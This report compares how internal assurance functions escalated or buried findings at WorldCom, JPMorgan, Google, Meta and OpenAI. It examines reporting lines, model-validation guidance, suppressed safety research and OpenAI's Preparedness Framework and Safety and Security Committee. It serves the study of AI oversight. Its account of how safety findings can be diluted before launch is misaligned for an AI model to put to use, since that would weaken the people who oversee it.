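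Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's vice president for internal audit, reported functionally to the board's audit committee and administratively to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was responsible for the accounts. Her department spent most of its time on operational audits, looking for waste and inefficiency, and left the financial statements to Andersen. Sullivan was also hard to challenge because of his reputation. According to IT World Canada, John Sidgmore, the chief executive at the time of the disclosure, said that Wall Street analysts would have named Sullivan among the two or three best finance chiefs in America, and that a lot of power had become concentrated in him.

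Cooper had clashed with Sullivan in March 2002, according to a Wall Street Journal article that October. The head of WorldCom's wireless business complained to her that Sullivan was taking $400 million out of a reserve for customers' unpaid bills. She asked Andersen about it, and the partner replied that he took instructions only from Sullivan. She then went to the audit committee. Sullivan backed down on the reserve but warned her to stay out of such matters in future.

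Her team began examining capital spending in late May, months earlier than planned. One of the auditors, Gene Morse, had obtained wide access to the accounting system through a colleague in information technology, and the team did much of its work at night to avoid attention. By contrast, WorldCom's staff had refused Andersen's repeated requests to see the computerised general ledger, where the company records its individual entries. When the fraud became public, Andersen said that Sullivan had not told it about the transfers. This excuse was self-serving and probably true, but an auditor that accepts a refusal to show it the ledger has already given up part of its independence.

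WorldCom later described these events in statements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. According to the first statement, Cooper found the questionable transfers and raised them with Sullivan and with David Myers, the controller. On about 11 June Sullivan asked her to delay the audit until the third quarter, saying he planned to write down some assets in the meantime. A large write-down would have removed some of the false assets from the books and presented them as an ordinary loss in value, leaving Cooper much less to find. Sidgmore later confirmed that Sullivan had mentioned possible write-offs at meetings earlier that month.

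Cooper carried on, and on about 12 June she and her colleague Glyn Smith contacted Max Bobbitt, the audit committee's chair. He asked her to speak to Farrell Malone of KPMG, WorldCom's new external auditor. They all met the following day and agreed to question Sullivan and Myers further, according to WorldCom's revised statement to the SEC. On 17 June Myers admitted to Cooper and Smith that he could not support the entries with any accounting standard. The audit committee took up the matter on 20 June, and Sullivan's written defence failed to persuade it. On 25 June WorldCom announced the restatement. It told investors that it had dismissed Sullivan and accepted Myers's resignation, and that Andersen had advised it that the 2001 audit report could not be relied on.

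The finding was made public 13 days after Cooper, the chief auditor, first called Bobbitt. Her second reporting line made this possible, since she already knew the committee and had a recognised reason to call its chairman. She was also lucky that KPMG had replaced Andersen on about 16 May, according to the Department of Justice's indictment of Sullivan, so Malone had never approved the accounts in question and had no earlier judgement to defend. The ledger entries were also unusually good evidence, because the question was whether Myers had a document to justify moving the money.

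Troy Normand, who worked in the finance department, had taken his concerns about the accounting up the ordinary chain of command to Sullivan, according to a memo by Cooper that CNN Money (2002) described. Sullivan had ordered the entries, and nothing changed. Normand stayed and helped to make more of the entries. He pleaded guilty to fraud in October 2002 and received probation.

Part of this account rests on WorldCom's own version of events. A U.S. House committee held a hearing in July 2002 but did not call Cooper or Bobbitt, because the Justice Department had asked it not to. The account's main points held up, however. Sullivan pleaded guilty in 2004, and by then a report commissioned by WorldCom's board had counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries. The company had filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002, less than a month after the announcement, and the fraud had been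 running for over a year when Cooper found it. Her reporting line to the audit committee worked well once she had a finding, but internal audit's narrow role had delayed the search.

### JPMorgan and the model that halved the risk

At JPMorgan, the warnings were in routine reports that managers saw, so the risk officers didn't need to uncover anything. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a report of about 300 pages published by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in March 2013, reconstructs what happened.

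The bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that had not been lent out. Its small London team also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge against losses elsewhere. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012, and it lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

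JPMorgan measured risk partly by value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio is likely to lose in a day. The bank used a 95% confidence level, so it expected a larger loss on about one trading day in 20. The VaR limit was $95 million for the CIO and $125 million for the whole bank. In mid-January 2012 the growing derivatives portfolio pushed both over their limits, and the bank's VaR stayed above its limit for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The request for their approval mentioned that the CIO was about to introduce an improved VaR model.

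The bank approved the new model on 30 January. The CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything to reduce risk. If VaR rises in proportion to portfolio size, the team could now expand its portfolio by 44% before reaching its old limit of $95 million (95 ÷ 66 ≈ 1.44). On the old model, a portfolio of that size would have had a VaR of $190 million, twice the limit.

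The CIO wanted a new model because it believed the old one overstated the risk, and it had started work on a replacement in 2011, before the breach. But the coming deadline put pressure on JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders and had to check the new model. According to the bank's own inquiry, which reported in January 2013, the group was pressed to finish quickly and may have become more willing to overlook flaws. It approved the model before the CIO had completed the improvements the group had asked for. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was.

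In May JPMorgan went back to the old model, which raised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from the published $67 million to $129 million.

VaR was one of several risk measures. Between January and April 2012 the CIO breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times, about half of them in April. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose if the extra interest that investors demand for lending to companies moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. By April the portfolio was more than eleven times as sensitive as that limit allowed. Breaches prompted discussion but did not oblige anyone to sell, and the subcommittee found that managers ignored them, raised the limits or criticised the measures.

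The CIO examined bad news more sceptically than good news. In February another measure, which estimated the losses the portfolio might suffer over a year in extreme conditions, rose to $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, a senior risk officer in the CIO, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The figure was close to the eventual loss, but this was partly a coincidence, because the measure was not designed to predict the most likely result. The CIO doubted this model, which more than doubled an estimate of risk, but adopted the VaR model, which halved another. The pooled failure rate of 2.7% in the invented example at the start was attractive for the same reason, because it was a defensible calculation that happened to fall below the threshold.

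Weiland, a risk officer in the CIO, reported to its head, Ina Drew, and had a weaker reporting line to the chief risk officer of the whole bank. The CIO's risk committee met only three times in 2011, and its usual attendees all came from the CIO. In January 2012 the bank appointed Irvin Goldman as the unit's chief risk officer, above Weiland, reporting mainly to Hogan. This was closer to what textbooks recommend, but it took effect just as the portfolio began its fastest growth. Goldman was new to the job, had little experience in risk management, and joined a unit where people were used to treating limits as negotiable. There is little sign that the new reporting line slowed the trading, and it was Drew who ordered it to stop on 23 March.

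The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, had the power to intervene that internal risk officers lacked, but it also failed to act at first. It received routine notices of the January breach and of the new model's effect and did not ask about them at the time. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million in penalties to the OCC and three other American and British regulators.

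### Who hires and pays the auditor now

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks of WorldCom's announcement, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2002. To make external auditors less dependent on management, the Act requires a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee must appoint the auditor, set its pay, oversee its work and settle its disagreements with management over financial reporting. Before the Act, boards could delegate much of this to the finance chief, and at WorldCom Andersen had behaved as though Sullivan were the client.

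Other provisions deal with the fees and with the route by which a disagreement travels:

- The auditor may not sell the client certain services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial information systems, and the committee must approve in advance any other work it does. Andersen earned more than half of its Enron fees from work outside the audit.
- The auditor must tell the committee about alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management, and which one it prefers.
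- The lead partner must leave the engagement after five years.
- The committee must have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. Normand could have used one to bypass Sullivan.
- Executives and directors commit an offence if they fraudulently influence, coerce or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading.

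The Act would have protected Bass only partly. An audit firm can still move a specialist to other work, and its partners still want to keep large clients. The stronger protection is a second review, which the Act required the new regulator of audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to mandate. Under the board's standards, a firm can't release an audit report until a reviewer from outside the engagement team has agreed. This gives the reviewer stop authority, which Bass never had, but the reviewer may still be a partner in the same firm and share in its profits.

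The Act did less for internal auditors. It still allowed a company's chief auditor to report to the finance chief, as Cooper had. Stock-exchange rules and professional standards fill some of the gap. The IIA standards described earlier, in effect since January 2025, recommend but do not require an administrative line to the chief executive. A company could therefore meet them and still have its chief auditor answer to the finance chief for budgets and daily affairs.

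Under the standards, a chief audit executive who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation can tolerate must also raise it with senior management. If that does not resolve the matter, the auditor must take it to the board, which decides what to do. Making escalation a duty gives the auditor some protection, because calling the committee chair is then part of the job and no longer looks like disloyalty.

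These rules changed who can dismiss an auditor and who must hear a disagreement, but the company still pays for its own audit. The evidence on whether the new arrangements make auditors report more bad news has to come from the surveys and experiments.

### Effective challenge and its revision in 2026

Nine months before JPMorgan approved its VaR model, bank supervisors had described the kind of failure it involved. In guidance issued in April 2011, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which it defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. It said such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

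The definition is useful because a function can have competence, influence or good incentives without the other two. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent enough to notice weaknesses in the VaR model and ask for repairs, but they had too little influence to delay approval until the CIO made the repairs. Their incentives were also mixed, because the unit that wanted the model was pressing them for a quick answer. According to the 2011 guidance, reviewers have more reason to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when the bank's pay practices support them.

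On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps the idea of effective challenge but defines it slightly differently. Challengers now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer includes incentives, although the agencies still mention conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

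The agencies have made independence a little less prominent in other ways. They now write that the quality of a model's validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience partly supports that view, because its review group was separate from the traders and still approved a defective model. But the pressure to hurry came from the unit whose limits were at stake, and a reviewer who depends on that unit would find it even harder to refuse. The agencies also accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, for example to meet an urgent business need. In that case, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

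The new guidance has little force. Under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticize banks simply for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of its scope, saying that these systems are new and changing quickly and that banks should rely on their general risk management for them. The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. So an AI developer that borrows effective challenge is using a principle that bank supervisors have not yet applied to the kind of model it builds.

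### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Accountants can judge a disputed decision against existing standards. When Cooper asked for a rule that allowed the transfers, nobody at WorldCom could cite one, and the dispute was nearly over. Standards don't settle everything, and Duncan's team found ways to read them that suited Enron. But Bass could still explain which requirement the Raptors failed to meet, and other accountants could check his reasoning. An AI tester who reports that safeguards fail in 18% of attempts may have no agreed rule to cite, because the company chose both the test and the meaning of "reliably".

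Personal liability is another difference. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's accounts, and they face prison if they knowingly certify false ones. A state board can take away an auditor's licence, as one did with Bass's, and investors can sue over misleading accounts. The members of an audit committee therefore understand that ignoring a finding about the ledger is a legal risk. People who test AI models have no comparable system of licences and professional discipline, so a head of safety cannot warn a launch executive that signing off would end both their careers.

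JPMorgan's case is the closest of the three to AI safety work. Its risk officers compared estimates of what might happen, produced by models that competent people could dispute, with limits the bank had set for itself. But the bank's mistake became clear within months, because the positions had market prices and the losses appeared in its accounts. A developer that wrongly decides its model is below a capability threshold may never find out, if misuse is rare or happens where the company cannot see it. The loss also fell mainly on JPMorgan and its shareholders, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on the public.

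## Google and Meta: internal research reviewed by executives and lawyers

Researchers at Google and Meta, like AI testers, have no equivalent of an accounting standard to cite when an executive disputes a result. Since 2020, staff at both companies have complained that managers and lawyers decided what their research could say. The evidence is less complete than for Challenger or WorldCom. Most of it comes from press reports on leaked documents and from allegations by former employees, which the companies dispute. Only a few points have reached a court.

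### Google and the Gebru paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, co-wrote a paper about large language models with four other Google scientists and a University of Washington researcher, according to Fortune (2020). Google was already using such models in its search engine. The paper drew on earlier studies of the energy needed to train these models and of bias in their training text. An academic who had read the submitted version called it "middle of the road", according to a magazine's reconstruction of the dispute, part of which is reprinted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*.

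Google approved the paper and the authors submitted it to a conference, Vice reported. Google then objected and asked Gebru to retract it or take her name off. She replied that she would stay only if Google met certain conditions, including explaining how the review had worked, and would otherwise negotiate a date to leave. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google told her it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation with immediate effect and cut off her e-mail. Gebru says Google fired her.

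Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave a different account in an e-mail to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments, Columbia Journalism Review reported. A "cross-functional team" then decided that the paper did not meet Google's standard for publication, partly because it ignored relevant research. Dean also said that Gebru had resigned, because she had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, according to MIT Technology Review. Gebru and members of her team rejected his description of the paper's quality.

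Missing citations are a normal reviewer complaint, and authors can usually fix them. Gebru objected mainly to the procedure, saying that someone senior could block a paper "with zero conversation". In both accounts, reviewers from outside the authors' team, with Dean's support, could stop a paper that Google had already approved. Gebru had little room to appeal, because Dean ran the whole research division. She wrote to an internal mailing list, and the dispute became public within days.

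The paper still appeared in March 2021 because Google could not withdraw the work of a co-author it did not employ. It was not a finding in the sense used for model testing, because no launch depended on it. But it criticised a technology that Google was building into its products, and the people who judged the paper's quality worked for Google.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Google had tightened its control of research some months before the dispute. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described a new review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or classifying people by race, gender or politics. Three employees told reporters Dave and Dastin that the review had begun in June. The list reprinted in Insurance Journal's *Google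 Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) also included the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper concerned the systems that choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, according to Hasnain, who reposted part of the Reuters article on a personal site. The published version instead described how such systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

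Google declined to comment on the report. Its reasoning, given on an internal page for researchers, was that apparently harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Those are real concerns for a large company, and some of the topics, such as location data, carry legal risk. But a public relations adviser's job is to protect the company's reputation, which gives them a stake in any study of bias in its products.

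The timing of the review also affects how much an outsider can discover. A journalist can compare a draft with a manager's rewrite of it, as with the recommendation paper, but has no draft to examine if a lawyer discouraged the study before it began.

### Facebook's integrity teams and the Haugen documents

At Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, findings often came with a proposal to change the product. The company uses the word "integrity" for its work against misinformation, harassment and other misuse. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on civic integrity, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, the SEC and the Wall Street Journal in 2021.

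Several of the documents concerned a change Facebook made to its news feed in 2018. To encourage what it called meaningful social interactions, the company gave more weight to posts that people were likely to comment on or share. Its data scientists found that the change rewarded angry and misleading posts. They proposed that Facebook stop favouring posts that were predicted to spread through long chains of sharing, and Facebook did so for posts about politics and health.

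In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed wider changes to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. According to the Journal, she reported afterwards that he would not launch them if they materially reduced the interactions measure. Nobody seems to have softened or delayed the finding before it reached him, and the proposal failed because he gave more weight to a growth target. Facebook replied that any ranking system will promote some objectionable content, and that it employed integrity staff to deal with such content.

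Facebook's public policy team, which lobbied politicians, also advised on its content rules. In October 2021 Politico described a December 2020 memo in which a data scientist complained that Facebook consulted the team on every significant change to the rules or their enforcement, and that the team's advice regularly protected powerful people. Because the team also lobbied, its members would have to face a senator whose posts a new rule might demote. Facebook said the team was one of several it consulted.

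Pay incentives had a similar effect, according to a researcher who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, told a Senate subcommittee that product teams at Facebook Marketplace rejected simple safety measures, such as stopping strangers from messaging users with a single click, because they feared any loss of engagement, the measure that largely determined their success and bonuses.

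Until 2021, integrity researchers at Facebook could write down their findings and share them widely inside the company, which is partly why Haugen could copy so much. This freedom also let careless writing circulate. One slide stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues, which the slide should have stated.

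### The virtual-reality research

Sattizahn and Meta disagree about what the company changed after Haugen's disclosures. He says the company locked its internal discussion groups, told researchers how to write reports to limit its risk, and assigned lawyers to anyone working on safety or young people. These researchers had to submit their plans, data and reports for approval at every stage.

In early 2022 Sattizahn moved to Meta's virtual-reality headset division. In his first studies there, 44% of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He alleges that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research and told him to present the problems as common to the whole industry. He also says that his team learned in Germany that underage children using the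 headsets had received demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence.

He also alleges that Meta opened its main virtual-reality app to people on phones and computers without any safety research. When he objected, managers told him that the purpose was to increase engagement.

Six current and former researchers made allegations of this kind, and Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified about them on 9 September 2025. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), the central claim was that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research. MyJoyOnline reported that Meta called the hearing's central claims "nonsense".

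Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, later answered Meta's replies in writing:

| Meta's reply | Sattizahn's answer |
|---|---|
| Privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent | The team did not interview the child or record identifying details, and the mother had consented |
| It has approved nearly 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022 | The whistleblowers carried out many of these themselves, under the lawyers' restrictions |
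| Lawyers do not approve or reject projects and never edit results | Lawyers edited almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosures |

The first dispute depends partly on what the team recorded. Privacy law might require a company to destroy the record of an interview, but that would hardly explain removing an anonymous finding from a report. The number of studies is weak evidence either way, since a lawyer could approve a study and still cut its most important question.

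If Sattizahn is right, lawyers could both change a report and prevent the work behind it. He says the lawyers told researchers who objected that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes". By his account, his managers offered no recognised way to escalate past the lawyers. The researchers eventually took their documents to Congress, where the law gives whistleblowers some protection. Meta's lawyers may have thought they were doing their job. A company's lawyers owe loyalty to the company and try to limit its liability, so they are poor judges of whether a safety finding should be kept.

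### What the courts have found

Some of the lawyers' advice has since come before judges. Many American states and families are suing Meta over harm to young users, and the District of Columbia asked for four internal documents in which researchers discussed what lawyers had told them. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023 and concern research on teenagers who use Meta's platforms. The judge's description of them does not mention virtual reality, so they support Sattizahn's general account but not his particular allegations.

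Judge Yvonne Williams described four Meta documents in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. A third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. It is perhaps the most worrying, because the advice applied to material the researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives, who could have changed the product.

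Communications between a company and its lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only "probable cause" (reasonable grounds for belief) and said she was not deciding whether Meta had committed misconduct by acting on the advice. Meta had not disputed in court that the messages were accurate. It disagreed with the ruling and told Engadget that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

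Other judges have reached different conclusions. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). That July the District's highest court refused to overturn Williams's order (Varona, 2026, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). It ruled that Meta had not shown the required "clear and indisputable" right to relief, without endorsing her reasoning.

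The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supported Meta in that appeal, cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Such advice to write carefully is ordinary, and a court that treated all of it as evidence of fraud would discourage companies from consulting lawyers about research. Williams's order concerned only advice to remove or block results while related lawsuits were under way.

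The argument over confidentiality has continued. In October 2026, Meta agreed to let an independent expert re-examine potentially thousands of documents it had withheld, according to *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026). The judge had criticised Meta's privilege claims and refused to let it use an AI tool for the review.

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors agreed that the company had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law at trial* (2026). They counted 75,000 violations, and at $5,000 each the penalty came to $375 million. A judge later added $567 million, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. A Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to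 pay $6 million to a woman who had used their services compulsively as a child, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts. Neither jury had to decide whether lawyers altered research. In October, PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported a much larger penalty of $25 billion over Facebook's statements about privacy.

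The New Mexico verdict makes it expensive for a company to hide a known harm. But an internal study is also evidence that the company knew, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody carry it out. Sattizahn describes this kind of caution at Meta, which he says considered some data too "risky" to have.

### Chatbot rules and automated reviews

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved rules that permitted its AI chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The rules were set out in a leaked document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, and Global News carried a report on it in August 2025.

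Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After reporters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said such content should never have been allowed, according to The Decoder.

Staff from any of these departments could presumably have questioned the passages or delayed the document. Perhaps someone did and was overruled, or perhaps nobody noticed a few bad examples in more than 200 pages. An ethicist's approval did not protect children, and Meta corrected the text only after outsiders asked about it.

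A few months earlier, Meta had begun to change how it reviewed new features. Human reviewers had assessed most of them for risks such as invasion of privacy or harm to minors. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) cited internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks it had to address before launch.

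Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, confirmed parts of this to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". The company said it would automate only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle complex ones, and that products in the European Union would keep a separate process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

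Automated review applies fixed rules, so a launch executive cannot negotiate a more lenient answer, and reviewers who spend less time on routine cases have more time for hard ones. But the decision depends on answers written by the product team. If the team misses a risk or understates it, the case may never reach a person who would ask further questions. Whoever defines "low risk" also gains much of the power that reviewers used to have.

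### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the one body at Meta whose decisions executives cannot edit. It rules on whether Meta was right to leave up or remove particular posts, and Meta must comply. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta may refuse. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations at least in part. The count is the Board's own.

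They suggest that AI companies set up similar bodies, with funding the company cannot take back and members it can remove only for cause. Neither Gebru nor Meta's researchers had these protections. But the Board's remit is narrow. It can order Meta to restore a photograph, but it does not approve product launches, so it could not have held back the virtual-reality app or the chatbot rules. A researcher also cannot bring it a dispute over an edited report.

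The Board also depends on Meta for information. In October 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment. The programme's scale had become public through the documents that Haugen copied.

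## OpenAI: who the safety teams have reported to since 2023

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors, can halt the release of a model, a power that Meta's Oversight Board lacks. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and an agreement with California's attorney general sets out the committee's powers. Much less is public about the safety staff, whose teams, heads and reporting lines have changed repeatedly. Most of what outsiders know about those changes comes from press reports, and OpenAI disputes one of the most important.

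| Date | Change | Who answered to whom afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The board dismisses Sam Altman, then reinstates him | Altman answers to a largely new board, without the co-head of the Superalignment team |
| December 2023 | OpenAI adopts its first Preparedness Framework | A new Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises management on model risks |
| May 2024 | Superalignment ends; the board forms the SSC | Other research teams take over the work; Altman sits on the SSC |
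| September 2024 | Altman leaves the SSC | Four outside directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, oversee management's safety decisions |
| October 2025 | OpenAI restructures | The foundation appoints the company's directors and keeps the SSC |
| July 2026 | Safety and research merge | The safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety |
| August 2026 | OpenAI describes its Preparedness work | Leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks report to Saachi Jain, head of safety |

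### The board crisis and the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up Superalignment, a research team meant to find ways for people to control AI systems more capable than themselves. The team did not vet launches. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Sutskever also sat on the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive. This gave the team an unusually direct escalation route, because he could take concerns to the other directors without anyone's permission.

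On 17 November 2023 the board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and Altman returned within five days. Sutskever and two other directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

Nobody has shown that the dismissal was about a particular safety finding. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If she is right, the directors could remove the chief executive but could not tell how well those processes worked. Removing him was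 also such a drastic step that three of them lost their seats over it, whereas a committee with the lesser power to delay a single model can use that power more than once.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike complained publicly that the company had put safety behind "shiny products", as the Italian news agency Adnkronos recalled in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023.

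The Preparedness team was closer to an assurance function, because it measured whether new models had dangerous capabilities. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provided for both the team and the SAG. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates that version to 18 December 2023 in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

OpenAI created the SSC on 28 May 2024, about two weeks after Leike resigned. Altman, who had the final say on launches, was one of four directors on the committee, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, which Fortune (2025) said people saw as making the committee more independent. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

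### From a test result to a launch decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets out how findings should be handled. Staff run automated tests on each new model that might reach a capability threshold and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff from across the company, reads the report. It can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study.

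The framework has two thresholds for each type of risk. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend either better ones or a more limited release.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a person he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without waiting for the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

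The SAG has a weak position by the IIA's standards for internal auditors. Management appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and controls the resources for the work. It could therefore drop a member who gave unwelcome advice by not renewing their term. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh views, which is a reasonable aim. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. An adviser who hopes for reappointment may read that as a request not to delay launches.

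Other rules help keep findings from being lost. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach the SAG and the group's reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. In the invented example, the tester could use this right to learn that an 18% failure rate had become 2.7%. A separate policy lets any employee report a suspected breach of the framework or a concern about how the company applies it.

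The framework has no equivalent of NASA's requirement to notify higher management in a formal dissent. OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes", but the framework does not require the chief executive to tell the committee when he rejects the SAG's advice, and unless he does, the directors must ask or hear about it from someone else.

### The memorandum with California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted by LAist, said the old nonprofit structure had made it hard to raise capital. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charitable assets, had to decide whether to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, lists the terms on which California agreed not to object.

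The memorandum requires the company to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the release would be permissible under the applicable thresholds. In the invented example, the committee could still stop the launch after the pooled figure fell below the limit, if it knew about the 18%.

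The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards consist mostly of the same people. Kolter is the exception, because the memorandum requires the SSC's chair to sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. It gives no reason, but a company director helps to set commercial plans and normally has to consider shareholders' returns, whereas the chair has no vote on the plans that his committee might disrupt. The company must still let him observe all its board and committee meetings and give him the information its directors receive.

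The other three members of the SSC also sat on the company's board when Fortune described the panel in November 2025. One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. These three could outvote Kolter if the committee decides by majority. However, they must ignore shareholders' financial interests in matters of safety and security, and attend annual training on their duties to each board. OpenAI's chief compliance officer gives that training with outside lawyers.

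California also required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the foundation's board. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) describes similar terms for Delaware. Neither state required the second director to join the SSC, so the committee's balance could stay the same.

The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. NASA's safety offices had no such right when their budgets shrank. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

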